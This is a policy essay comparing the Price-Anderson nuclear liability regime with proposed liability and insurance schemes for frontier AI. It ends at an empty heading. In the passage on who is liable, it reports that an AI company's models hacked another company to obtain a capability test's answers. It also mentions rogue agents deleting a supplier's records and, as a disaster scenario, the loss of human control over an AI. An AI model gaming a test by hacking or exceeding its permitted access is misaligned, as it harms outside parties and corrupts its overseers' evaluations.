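# Applying the Price-Anderson Nuclear Liability Regime to Frontier AI

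## What the Price-Anderson Act does and how it developed

The Price-Anderson Act is a 1957 United States law on liability and compensation for nuclear accidents. It requires each company with a federal licence to run a reactor (a licensee) to carry insurance against claims from the public. If an accident costs more than that insurance can pay, the owners of all the country's large reactors share the excess, up to a fixed sum per reactor. The Act also sets a liability cap, the most that all liable parties together must pay for one accident. Congress has amended the law repeatedly and in 2024 extended it to the end of 2065. Several scholars and think tanks now propose a similar arrangement for frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Their products might also cause losses larger than any one company could pay.

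Since 1982, the federal government has no longer been committed to paying damages from accidents at large commercial reactors once the nuclear industry's money runs out, though many summaries leave the impression that it is. The confusion comes from the word "indemnity", which means a promise to pay damages that somebody else owes. From 1957 the government gave licensees such a promise, up to a stated sum. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), a short briefing for Congress, still states that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, "indemnifies (protects) its reactor licensees against damage awards above that limit", meaning the cap on liability. The same briefing later explains that any payment above the cap would need the approval of Congress, and that the Act specifies no source for the money. The cap therefore limits what the licensee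 owes without giving injured people anyone else to claim from.

### Why private insurance fell short

Until 1954 the federal government owned the country's reactors and carried the risk itself. The Atomic Energy Act of that year opened the field to private firms. *Legislative History of Government Contractor Indemnification Under the Price-Anderson Act* (Brown, 2021), a study for a group of energy contractors, reports that firms were slow to enter because nobody knew who would pay for a disaster. Francis McCune, who ran General Electric's atomic products division, was the first to warn Congress. According to the NRC's official history of early reactor regulation, he told a 1954 hearing that an accident could cost more than the entire assets of a contractor or an insurer. He wanted private firms to buy what insurance they could, with the government covering losses above that.

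In June 1955 a study group of insurance executives, working from government records, reported that the potential for a nuclear catastrophe was remote but more serious than anything then known in industry. That October, insurers thought they could offer $25 million of liability cover per plant. By May 1956 they had organized much of the American insurance business into three pools, which together offered about $60 million to $65 million per plant for property damage and liability. No other industry had been able to buy more than $15 million.

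Even this unusual effort fell well short of what an accident might cost. An insurer normally spreads a risk over many similar policies and sets the price from a record of past claims. With reactors, insurers had a handful of policies, no useful record, little premium income and the chance of a single enormous claim. More than sixty years later, Hanson (2021), as NRC chairman, approved a report to Congress that lists much the same obstacles (*Policy Issue Notation Vote Response Sheet*).

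At a closed seminar in March 1956, Consolidated Edison's president, Hudson Searing, said that the utility would build its reactor but would not load the fuel until someone solved the insurance problem. Other utilities said they would not even begin construction. Some caution is in order about whether the companies would really have stayed out, since they stood to gain from protection and two bills offering it were already before Congress. A year earlier, Searing had told Congress that the lack of insurance would not hold up the project. Representative Chet Holifield, who wanted the government to build reactors itself, remarked that companies which had campaigned for private nuclear power were now "putting their big toe in the water" and finding it cold. An expert panel under the newspaper publisher Robert McKinney had found in January 1956 that the insurance problem would not delay any substantial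 private activity for at least two or three years, and it saw a federal insurance program as a threat to private enterprise.

There was nevertheless a sound argument behind the lobbying. A company is judgment-proof when it cannot pay the damages it could owe. If a firm with $10 million in assets causes $1 billion of harm, it loses its $10 million and the victims go without the rest, so the firm has little financial reason to guard against the larger loss. Ordinary liability law therefore deters a rich company more than a poor one. Contractors for the Department of Energy have told Congress that they would refuse nuclear work without the Act's protection, and Brown suggests that the department might then have to turn to less competent firms with few assets to lose. The contractors have an interest in making this argument, but it assumes only that they can work out how much they stand to lose.

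### The $500 million figure and WASH-740

Nobody knew how much a nuclear accident would cost. In May 1956 Willard Libby, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC, the body that then both promoted and regulated nuclear power), told Congress that he estimated property damage of $50 million to $200 million if a reactor of 100,000 thermal kilowatts released everything in its core. Four weeks later the AEC restated its figures in terms of electrical output, which is how utilities describe their plants. On that basis, a plant of 100,000 electrical kilowatts could do up to $600 million of damage, and one of 200,000, the size of Commonwealth Edison's planned Dresden plant, could do up to $900 million.

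By then the bill already contained its main figure, $500 million of federal indemnity on top of the private cover. Senator Clinton Anderson, who chaired the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy and had run an insurance agency before entering politics, had proposed it. According to the NRC history, the committee's staff director, James Ramey, had no hard evidence and suggested $500 million because it was halfway between zero and a billion. Anderson liked the figure because he thought Congress would not sign "a blank check". The AEC's own staff had drafted a bill with no ceiling, reasoning that any limit would be arbitrary and might leave victims short. The committee kept its $500 million figure, and the revised damage estimates did not affect that decision.

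In 1957 the AEC published *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants*, better known by its code name, WASH-740. The study examined the worst possible accidents at a typical reactor of 500 thermal megawatts. As Time later summarized it, such an accident could kill 3,400 people, injure 43,000 and cause about $7 billion in property damage. That was more than ten times the $600 million of damage the AEC had estimated the year before for a plant of similar size. At the AEC's ratio of four thermal kilowatts to one electrical kilowatt, the reactor in WASH-740 was only a quarter larger.

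WASH-740 is weak evidence about how dangerous reactors were. The AEC judged a catastrophe extremely unlikely, but the study did not properly calculate the probability, as the Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)* points out. The study was strong evidence that the available insurance was inadequate, because its worst-case damage estimate was more than a hundred times the coverage the insurance pools had put together. A 1965 update raised the estimates to $17 billion in damage and 45,000 deaths.

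### The bargain of 1957

The House and Senate passed the bill in July and August 1957, with little controversy or discussion according to EBSCO, and it became law on September 2. It is named after Anderson and Melvin Price, a representative from Illinois. The act required licensees to buy $60 million of liability insurance, the most the market could supply. This primary insurance paid first, and the government indemnified licensees for the next $500 million. The act capped liability at the total of $560 million.

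The same money covered the firms that designed, built or supplied the plant, so a victim could bring a claim to the licensee without working out which firm was responsible. Lawyers call this channeling, which means directing all claims from an accident to one payer, whoever caused the harm.

Congress wanted to guarantee money for the public after a disaster and to remove the threat of ruinous liability that kept private firms out of the industry. These aims are compatible up to the liability cap, because the insurance that protects the company also pays the victims, but they conflict above it. In 1957 Congress gave priority to protecting companies. After an accident on the scale of WASH-740, $560 million would have covered eight cents of each dollar of property damage, and any further compensation would have depended on a later act of Congress.

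Holifield had also seen a risk of moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss. In a dissent from the committee's 1956 report, he argued that the bill would create a financial climate in which private companies could take undue risks with public safety. If "hardheaded insurance companies" would not cover a reactor in full, he argued, the public should not have to bear the rest of the risk. He favored putting the early reactors on isolated government sites until engineers had more experience with them.

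Congress has never directly answered this objection. It has relied mostly on licensing, inspection and penalties to keep operators careful. The Department of Energy's contractors also have federal indemnity under the Act, and according to Brown, Congress declined in both 1957 and 1988 to withdraw it in cases of gross negligence or willful misconduct. In 1988 it strengthened the civil and criminal penalties for contractors instead.

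### Amendments from 1965 to 2024

One of the first revisions to the Act came in 1965, when insurers were ready to offer more than $60 million in cover. Congress provided that the federal indemnity would shrink by a dollar for every dollar of additional private cover, so the total stayed at $560 million.

In 1966 Congress made it easier for victims to win in court. In an ordinary negligence case, the injured person has to prove that the defendant was careless, which is hard when the evidence is inside a wrecked reactor. Under strict liability, the defendant is liable for harm without proof of carelessness. A firm that blasts rock with dynamite, for example, pays for a neighbor's cracked wall even if it followed every precaution. Many states had no such rule for nuclear accidents in 1966. Congress arranged for defendants to waive certain defenses, including lack of fault, instead of imposing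 strict liability directly. The waivers apply once the regulator formally finds that an accident was an extraordinary nuclear occurrence, meaning a large and harmful release of radiation. Almost all states have since adopted strict liability on their own, so the waivers matter less than they did.

The 1975 amendments shifted the risk from the taxpayer to the industry. Congress created the retrospective assessment, a charge that every licensee of a large reactor owes only after an accident whose losses exceed the primary insurance. The industry pool is the most that these charges can raise in total. At first each reactor owed no more than $5 million, but the pool grew with the number of reactors, and by November 1982 the pool and the primary insurance had replaced the federal indemnity for large plants. Some doubted that the $560 million cap was enough. Congress kept it but added a statement,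 here called the congressional pledge, that it would review any accident whose damages exceeded the cap and act to protect the public.

Those doubts were justified, if only because of inflation. According to the report that Hanson approved, the original $560 million was worth about $5 billion in 2019 dollars, but by 1982 the same sum was worth only $1.48 billion. Inflation had reduced the public's protection by some 70 percent.

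In 1988, Congress raised the maximum assessment to $63 million per reactor, which lifted the cap from about $715 million to more than $7 billion, and required regular adjustments of the assessment for inflation. The $63 million was a compromise between compensating victims and not overburdening utilities. Legislators observed that it was less than a third of what a utility would pay in insurance premiums over a reactor's forty-year life. The 1988 law also allowed a surcharge of up to 5 percent on each assessment if the money ran out, and gave federal courts jurisdiction over the claims. It also established that the Act covered evacuations the authorities ordered as a precaution before any radiation had escaped, a question government auditors had raised in 1981.

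The next renewal took years, and the NRC's authority to bring new plants under the Act lapsed twice between August 2002 and August 2005. Existing plants kept their protection because a reactor stays covered for as long as it operates, but the owner of a new one would have had none. In 2005, the U.S. Senate's *Senate Report 109-99* repeated the familiar justification that Congress had acted in 1957 because the risk of extraordinary liability would make insurance prohibitively expensive and hold back nuclear power. The law that followed extended the Act to 2025 and raised the assessment to $95.8 million. It also allowed a plant made up of several small reactors to be charged as a single reactor, to accommodate designs that developers hoped to build.

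As the 2025 deadline approached, the Department of Energy's *Price Anderson Act Report to Congress* recommended that the Act continue. The NRC agreed but proposed extending it by ten years instead of the usual twenty, mainly because companies were beginning to deploy new kinds of reactor, as Morgan Lewis' *NRC Concludes No Major Congressional Changes Necessary to Price-Anderson Act* (2021) explains. Congress extended it by forty years, to 2065. The industry still regards the liability limits as a precondition for building any new reactor in the United States, according to the Congressional Research Service, and the long extension gives investors a settled rule for the working life of a plant. The disadvantage is that Congress will not face another expiry deadline for four decades. The large revisions of 1975, 1988 and 2005 all came with a renewal, when the approaching expiry forced Congress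 to review the sums.

### The layers today

The current amounts below come from the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, last revised in 2025. The Congressional Research Service gives the same figures and their total.

| Layer | Who pays | Amount for one accident |
|---|---|---|
| Primary insurance | The private insurers of the site where the accident happens | $500 million |
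| Industry pool | The owners of all 95 participating reactors, up to about $158 million per reactor | About $15 billion |
| Surcharge | The same owners, up to 5 percent more, or about $7.9 million per reactor | About $0.75 billion |
| Liability cap | Liable parties owe nothing beyond the layers above | About $16.3 billion in total |
| Congressional pledge | Whoever Congress decides should pay | No fixed sum |

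The 95 reactors are the 94 now operating and one unit at San Onofre in California that still takes part in the pool. Without the surcharge, the total is about $15.5 billion. These amounts have risen since the 2021 report to Congress, when the primary insurance was $450 million, the assessment was about $131 million, and the total with the surcharge was $13.4 billion.

Over a longer period, however, the total fell in real terms. In 2019 dollars, it was worth $15.86 billion in 1988 and roughly a sixth less by 2021. Congress had indexed the charge on each reactor to inflation, but the total still shrank because the number of reactors subject to the charge dropped, from 110 in 1996 to 94 in 2020.

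The federal government still indemnifies small reactors and Department of Energy contractors, which may be one reason so many descriptions of the Act still mention federal indemnity. Reactors of less than 100 electrical megawatts remain under the old $560 million limit, and the government pays whatever their required insurance does not, up to that limit. The Department of Energy's contractors need not buy insurance, and the government covers their entire liability, up to $16.6 billion. For large commercial plants, the industry pool covers liability above the first $500 million, and no American accident has yet been costly enough to draw on it.

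## Who pays now when a frontier AI model causes large losses

The United States has no industry pool for AI losses like the one for nuclear accidents. Anyone who suffers a loss because of a frontier model has to find a defendant and prove a case under ordinary liability law, most of which is state law. If they win, their compensation still depends on whether the defendant can pay.

### Negligence and product liability

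Negligence is the default rule, and it requires the injured party to prove that the developer's carelessness caused the harm. Suppose a criminal uses a model to break into a hospital's network. The hospital would have to prove that a reasonable developer would have made the model refuse, that a refusal would have prevented the attack, and that the developer is still responsible despite the criminal's own choice. Few courts have considered what reasonable care means for a company that trains AI models, and much of the evidence would be in the developer's own test records.

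Injured parties can also sue under product liability, claiming that a product was defective because a safer design was available or because the maker failed to warn of a danger. It has long been doubtful whether software counts as a product. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* explains that in Garcia v. Character.AI, a case about a chatbot and a minor's suicide, the court held that the app could be a product because the claim concerned the app's design and not the ideas the chatbot expressed. The court let the claim proceed but did not decide whether the developer was liable. The case also involved a consumer app and a single death, so it offers limited guidance for a catastrophe. Product liability generally does not cover purely financial losses either, such as those from an AI-assisted cyberattack that stopped thousands of firms from trading but damaged no property.

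In testimony to senators, the Institute for Law & AI argued that existing law would work well in some respects but could penalize the wrong parties and leave victims uncompensated. Courts decide one case at a time and may take years to produce rules that a developer could plan around.

### Developer, deployer or user

A nuclear plant has one obvious operator, but an AI system usually has a developer that trained the model, a business that put it into use (the deployer) and a user who gave it instructions. The Fulcrum lists all three as possible defendants and notes that current law often leaves unclear which of them is liable.

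The problem is harder with AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. If a retailer's agent deletes a supplier's records, the retailer can blame the model, and the developer can blame the instructions or access the retailer gave the agent. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that few precedents address who owes damages for a rogue agent or how careful developers have to be. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security told Eastland that it remained "unsettled" whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to harm, or whether users share responsibility for their instructions.

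Scholars disagree about who should be liable. Pearson (2026) argues for shielding end users from negligence claims because the technology is too complex and unpredictable for them to judge. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Cristian Trout (2025), who works for the specialist insurer Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, sees a growing consensus that developers can usually prevent harm more cheaply than users or operators can. Trout notes that this view comes with a range of caveats and does not try to prove it.

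The law can be unclear even when one company fills every role. In 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked another AI company, Hugging Face, to get the answers to a test of their hacking ability, Semafor reported. OpenAI had both built the models and run the test. But the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, depends heavily on what a person knew or intended. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate hearing on September 30 that current law is hard to apply to AI agents' conduct when no human meant to commit the crime, according to 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, a Taiwanese news report. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, also found that existing laws may not give a clear answer.

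### The federal position in late 2026

The Trump administration has mostly favored relying on existing law. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, argue that existing liability law would do more for safety than new rules, according to Eastland. President Trump has said that the Justice Department should step in if models get out of hand. The argument for liability has some force, since the prospect of damages can influence a company without a regulator deciding in advance which precautions it should take. But this works only if developers can tell roughly what they would owe, and legal experts told Eastland that existing cybersecurity and product liability laws may be too weak.

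Members of both parties have proposed changing those laws. The most developed bill is the AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced on September 29, 2025. The bill tracker congress.wiki lists it as S. 2937, before the Senate Judiciary Committee. It would create a federal product liability claim against developers for defective design, failure to warn and breach of express warranty, and add a form of strict liability. A deployer would be liable if it modified the system without authorization or misused it. According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025), a deployer could ask the court to dismiss it from a case if the developer is available and solvent. A victim could therefore still pursue the deployer if the developer had gone bankrupt. The bill's table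 of contents lists no insurance requirement.

Hawley has since joined Chris Murphy, a Democrat, in sponsoring the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reported on October 1 that the two senators had introduced the bill. According to 葉, developers would face civil and criminal liability if they failed to take reasonable precautions against hacking and knew, or should have known, that their agent was capable of it. Operators would be liable if they knew that their agent would recklessly cause damage by hacking. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) noted that Hawley's position put him at odds with the White House and much of his party.

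In the House, Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on October 7 as a discussion draft (Trahan press release, via Targeted News Service), so it is at an earlier stage than either Senate bill. It would make it easier for third parties, meaning people with no contract with the developer, to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Third parties would probably make up most of the victims of a large accident.

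Two other proposals would give developers a duty of care, a legal obligation to take precautions against certain harms. A draft called the Trump America AI Act would impose this duty on both developers and deployers and cover foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a narrower duty for developers of the most capable models. Developers would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, but the senators had published no text by mid-September, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

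Congress has passed none of these proposals, and any still pending when the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse. Democrats, who won both chambers in November, may then try to clarify when AI companies are responsible for harm, though the Reuters reporting in EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026) identifies no specific bill.

### What insurance covers

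Most business insurance policies now in force predate the spread of generative AI. People in the industry generally agree that these policies cover losses from generative AI, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CSIS. Trout is more cautious because insurers could argue that general wording does not cover dangers specific to AI, although courts tend to read ambiguous policies in the customer's favor.

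This cover may soon shrink. In April 2026 The Information, a technology news outlet, reported that state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. More than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for exclusions in 2026, according to CSIS. Approval lets an insurer add an exclusion when a policy is renewed, so these figures do not measure how many customers have lost cover.

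Insurers have some of the same reasons to be cautious about frontier AI as they had with reactors in the 1950s. They have little record of past losses and cannot reliably say how large a loss could be. They also cannot easily see which models a customer uses or how well the customer controls them. Simultaneous claims are a bigger problem with AI than with reactors, because a reactor accident happens at one site, while a fault in a popular model could produce claims from thousands of unrelated customers at once.

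A few specialist insurers now sell policies that expressly cover AI, but CSIS reports limits of only $25 million to $50 million per customer. OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of cover, less than the $500 million of primary insurance at a single American nuclear site. It is also less than insurers offered each reactor in 1957, which was $60 million, or more than $500 million in 2019 dollars.

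Even $300 million might not be available after a catastrophe. Trout considers it almost certain that existing policies exclude war-like acts, nuclear or radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, any of which an AI disaster might involve. Policies also limit the total an insurer pays for claims arising from the same error. Under a $5 million limit, for example, the insurer would pay at most $5 million in total for 50 lawsuits over one data breach.

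Contracts move some of the remaining risk away from developers. AI vendors commonly limit what they owe a business customer to the fees that customer paid over the previous twelve months. A company that spends $100,000 a year on a model and loses $10 million because of it could recover at most 1 percent of its loss. CSIS observes that such caps shift the risk to deployers, and from them to consumers. The AI LEAD Act has a title on unconscionable limits of this kind, and a model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, would void contracts that shift a frontier developer's liability onto other businesses. The caps do not normally bind people who never signed the contract, so bystanders could still sue the developer for their full losses.

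### Whether developers could pay

For losses far above these insurance limits, victims would depend on the developer's own money. Trout tested whether the main companies could survive a sudden liability of $20 billion. He chose that figure because it is roughly the most insurance any one company can buy, and he did not estimate how much harm AI might do. The table shows his findings, based on company finances in mid-2025.

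| Developer | Finances in mid-2025 | Could it pay $20 billion? |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon | Net assets and yearly revenue each in the hundreds of billions | Almost certainly |
| OpenAI | Valued at $300 billion; $3.7 billion of revenue and a loss of about $5 billion in 2024 | Only if investors supplied more money |
| Anthropic | Valued at about $60 billion; revenue running at about $2 billion a year | Probably not, unless investors supplied more money |
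| xAI | Valued at $80 billion; revenue running at about $100 million a year | More likely than the other startups |
| Mistral, Cohere | Revenue of about $30 million and $100 million a year | Probably not |

Trout's view of xAI relies partly on Elon Musk's personal fortune, then about $374 billion. But shareholders do not normally owe their company's debts, so victims could count on that money only if Musk chose to provide it.

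The mid-2025 figures may understate what some of the startups could pay now. Trout noted that their revenues were growing fast, especially Anthropic's. Anthropic has also shown it can absorb a large claim. It agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case over pirated books and, according to CSIS, is paying from its own balance sheet. The settlement equaled about nine months of revenue at the company's mid-2025 rate.

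Revenue is a poor guide to what a company could pay in damages, though. None of the startups was profitable when Trout wrote, and he cited projections of growing losses for those that train and run the most advanced chatbots. CSIS adds that Anthropic is reportedly considering using investors' money for future settlements. A $20 billion judgment would be more than thirteen times the copyright settlement, and the company would probably need investors to cover much of it. Investors might refuse, because a serious AI accident could lower the value of every AI company just when the developer needed money.

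By contrast, any one of the four very large technology companies in the table could probably pay more than the $16.3 billion that the whole American nuclear industry would owe after an accident. They too could be judgment-proof against a much larger loss, but Trout's test does not establish how large.

Trout was surprised to conclude that inability to pay is not the main reason developers take too little care. He thinks the race for market share matters at least as much, and doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. Trout acknowledges that this is an appeal to intuition. It also concerns only how careful developers would be, and victims would still go without compensation if the developer ran out of money.

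In that case the victims would become creditors in a bankruptcy. Lenders with collateral would generally be paid first, and the victims would share what remained with suppliers and other unsecured creditors. Congress has not given AI victims any pledge like the one in the Price-Anderson Act. On October 28, 2026, Representatives Greg Casar and Maxine Waters proposed a nonbinding resolution against federal rescues of AI companies that become insolvent. Luckey (2026), in *Democrats Push to Prevent Taxpayer Bailouts for AI Companies*, reports that the sponsors were thinking of a collapse of the AI market and want failing companies to go through bankruptcy instead.

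## The proposals for an AI version of the Act

Five proposals from 2024 to 2026 would adapt parts of the Price-Anderson Act to AI. They share the premise that some losses from AI could exceed what private insurers will cover. They differ on whether to start with liability law or with the money to pay claims, and on how much of the losses the government should cover. According to CSIS, deep learning researcher Yoshua Bengio has also called on governments to make AI companies buy liability insurance on the nuclear model.

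### Limited liability for the developer alone

The proposal closest to nuclear law came from Cristian Trout, then an independent researcher, who later joined the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) argues that the developer of a frontier model should bear limited, strict and exclusive liability to outsiders for a Critical AI Occurrence. Trout uses this term for an event that causes, or easily could have caused, catastrophic losses. Lawmakers would have to decide which events qualify, and Trout suggests that they could use a minimum dollar loss, particular technical failures, the kind of threat (such as a biological weapon) or the kind of target (such as critical infrastructure).

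The words "easily could have caused" would cover accidents that did relatively little damage. For example, a model might break into a power company's network and do $2 million of damage before engineers cut it off. If it could easily have blacked out a whole region, the developer would owe the $2 million without anyone having to prove carelessness. The two sides would then argue about how close the event came to a catastrophe. Inspectors can measure how much radiation escaped after a reactor accident, but nobody has an equivalent measure for an AI near miss.

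Strict liability in this scheme removes most defenses based on the developer's care or the victim's conduct, though the developer could still argue that the claimant wrongfully caused the accident or failed to limit the damage afterward. Exclusive liability means that victims could sue only the developer, not the business that deployed the model or the user who gave it instructions. Under American nuclear law, by contrast, a reactor supplier can still be liable for an accident, but the operator's insurance and the industry pool pay on its behalf. Trout wants exclusivity partly because it makes insurance cheaper. If ten companies each buy cover against the same accident, insurers have to hold money against ten policies, whereas they can put all that money behind one policy if only one company is liable.

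Trout argues that a liability cap need not make developers more careless, because bankruptcy already limits what they can lose. If Congress set the cap well above what developers could pay and required them to carry insurance, they would have more at stake than they do now. Trout expects premiums to be prohibitive without a cap.

Trout also doubts that a cap much greater than $200 billion would make developers more careful. Past some point, he thinks, they would run out of useful precautions and cut back their activity instead. Economists distinguish between these two responses. A trucking firm, for example, can drive more carefully or drive fewer miles. Trout counts the lost activity as a loss to the public because frontier AI may bring large public benefits. Readers who think developers should hold off training the most dangerous models would welcome the reduction, so for them this argument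 for a cap fails.

Trout offers a $200 billion cap only as an example and gives no calculation for it. It is about twelve times the nuclear cap of $16.3 billion. He later put the most insurance any one company can buy at roughly $20 billion, so commercial insurers could cover only about a tenth of such a cap. The 2024 paper does not propose the Act's second layer, a charge on the whole industry after an accident. It mentions a developer-owned insurer mainly as a way to keep commercial insurers from abusing a monopoly, and it leaves wholly uninsurable risks to a companion paper on a government indemnity program.

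One of Trout's reasons for compulsory insurance was that developers are partly judgment-proof, though he later decided that this was not the main reason they take too little care. A stronger reason is the winner's curse. The companies leading the AI race are likely to be those that most underestimate its dangers, because a company with a more accurate view would have moved more slowly. A premium makes each company pay now based on an insurer's estimate of the risk instead of its own. This argument applies to rich developers as much as to poor ones. Compulsory insurance would also stop the safest developers from going uninsured and leaving insurers with the riskiest.

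### Cover for losses that insurers cannot price

In the law-review article *Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies*, Renee Henson (2025) compares AI with nuclear energy when it was new, profitable and wholly unpredictable. Henson argues that insurers cannot price harm from AI by their traditional methods, and proposes government-backed insurance similar to the Price-Anderson Act, together with a pricing model and oversight. Henson's aims of letting the technology progress and compensating the people it hurts are close to those of Congress in 1957.

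The article's examples, however, are health care, including the tools that hospitals use to manage risk, and transport, including self-driving vehicles. Harm in these fields differs greatly from a reactor accident. If software used in many hospitals wrongly rates sick patients as low-risk, it harms them one at a time. Self-driving cars likewise have many separate collisions. Insurers can eventually use the record of such losses to set prices, as they already do for medical malpractice and ordinary car crashes. The case for permanent government backing is therefore weaker here than for a rare catastrophe, unless one fault causes thousands of accidents at once.

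Henson's pricing model would address how much to charge each member, a question the Act mostly avoids. The nuclear industry pool sets the same maximum charge for every large reactor, regardless of its safety record. That is tolerable when the members all run similar plants under one regulator. A scheme that covered both hospital software and driverless cars could hardly charge every product the same amount.

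Nicholas Stetler's *Reinsuring AI* (2025) proposes three tiers of cover for frontier AI. Developers would have to buy private liability insurance. An industry-run pool would absorb recurring losses short of a catastrophe. The federal government would provide reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers, against rare and very large losses. The proposal draws on the Price-Anderson Act, federal support for terrorism, crop and flood insurance, and the history of medical malpractice cover.

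Stetler's plan uses an industry pool for a different purpose than the Act does. Reactor owners pay into their pool only after a very costly accident, whereas Stetler's pool would pay for smaller, repeated claims and leave the largest losses to the federal government. In this respect, his plan is closer to the 1957 Act, under which federal money covered losses above the limit of private insurance, than to the law since 1982. The change also weakens one of the Act's better incentives. A company that might owe a fortune for a rival's catastrophe has good reason to worry about how the rival behaves, but much less reason if the pool pays only modest claims and taxpayers cover the catastrophe.

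Stetler also leaves out licensing, arguing that it would require a regulator to predict which models are dangerous. Instead, developers would have to meet safety conditions to be eligible for cover, and the program could revise those conditions as the technology changed. Stetler's version in the *Southern Illinois University Law Journal* adds that public reinsurance would help officials detect new threats earlier. Both benefits depend on developers joining the scheme. The nuclear law ensures that operators take part by tying insurance to the licence they need to run a reactor. An AI program without licences would need some other way to catch developers that had not bought cover.

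### A $100 billion disaster

The longest of the five proposals appears in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), which AIUC published in July 2026. Its 37 authors include people from Anthropic, OpenAI, the broker Aon and the insurer QBE, though only Trout is assumed to endorse every claim. Most of the report concerns everyday insurance for businesses that use AI agents. It argues that insurers could offer these businesses billions of dollars of cover by 2030 if the industry cooperates on standards and shares incident data.

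The last part of the report is about disasters that private insurance cannot cover. Trout and colleagues expect losses in the low tens of billions of dollars to strain the private market without exceeding its capacity. They expect the market to offer almost no coverage for losses above $50 billion, the range in which they put AI-assisted bioterrorism and the loss of human control over an AI system. For comparison, they estimate American losses from the faulty CrowdStrike software update of 2024 at tens of billions of dollars, and from the September 11 attacks at about $150 billion in today's money.

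In the report's main scenario, a disaster does about $100 billion of direct damage and then reduces American GDP by several trillion dollars over five years. Insurers would rush to exclude AI from their policies, businesses would stop adopting it, regulators would react harshly and investors would sell. The report gives the example of September 11, after which insurers cut back their terrorism cover. Airlines and builders could no longer meet the insurance terms in their bank loans, and flights and large construction projects stopped until the government stepped in.

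That comparison does not support an estimate in the trillions. By the report's figures, the deaths and property damage of September 11 account for $56 billion of the $150 billion, so the total loss was less than three times the direct loss. In the AI scenario, the total would be at least twenty times the direct loss. Trout and colleagues expect a bigger shock because the American economy depends heavily on AI. They cite estimates that AI investment contributed over one percentage point of economic growth in 2025, and that the leading AI companies produced about three-quarters of the gains on the S&P 500 stock index since the release of ChatGPT. If this explains the size of the loss, though, a federal insurance scheme would prevent only part of it, because a backstop could keep insurers in the market but would not stop shareholders from selling.

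In *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, Rosanes calls the $100 billion figure "a risk scenario, not a forecast". Trout and colleagues leave detailed work on AI catastrophes to later research.

They suggest that frontier developers pay for such a disaster by forming a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. Members who had to pay for each other's accidents would have reason to inspect one another and to fund safety research that no single company would pay for alone. Their model is Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual that nuclear operators own and that is not part of the Price-Anderson Act. Operators backed it after the Three Mile Island accident because they had found that they carried large uninsured losses of their own, whereas the Act's industry pool exists to compensate the public.

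The report also considers catastrophe bonds, whose buyers put up money in advance and lose it if a specified disaster happens. It suggests these bonds would contribute little, because they are an expensive source of money and supply only about 0.5 percent of cover in the cyber market. Buyers would also know far less than developers about how likely a disaster was. On liability, the report favors much of Trout's earlier scheme and adds that the rest of the industry could pay what a bankrupt developer could not.

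The government would absorb losses above these private layers. In exchange, it could demand security measures, transparency and a share of the premiums. The paper suggests that the government could also give insurers summary scores from classified tests of how much a model could help someone build a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack. No private tester could produce those scores, which concern the losses that insurers find hardest to price.

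The dollar amounts that others have taken from this report should be treated with caution. In its text, $500 million and about $13 billion are the sizes of the first two layers of the nuclear scheme, and the proportions in its diagram of AI cover are labeled as illustrative. CSIS, however, describes the report as sketching an AI scheme with about $500 million of private retention (the part of a loss that falls on the developer or its own insurers) and an industry pool in the low tens of billions. Nobody has yet worked out from these numbers what AI developers could afford or what an AI disaster would require.

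AIUC certifies and insures AI agents, so it has a commercial interest in persuading businesses that they need more cover. Rosanes reports that some people in the industry have raised this and think the warnings are overstated. AIUC's estimate that about $200 billion of economic gain over ten years depends on insurers doing their part deserves particular caution. AIUC took an International Monetary Fund (IMF) forecast that AI will raise American GDP by up to 5.4 percent and scaled it by the country's AI preparedness score. A fall in the score from 0.77 to 0.71 removes $154 billion, and a rise to 0.79 adds $51 billion. AIUC picked both alternative scores, and the calculation does not show that better insurance would change the score at all.

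The commercial interest is less of a concern in the part on catastrophes, because there the authors say that private insurers could not supply most of the money. But a federal backstop would still make it safer for companies like AIUC to sell the lower layers of insurance.

### A backstop that waits for evidence

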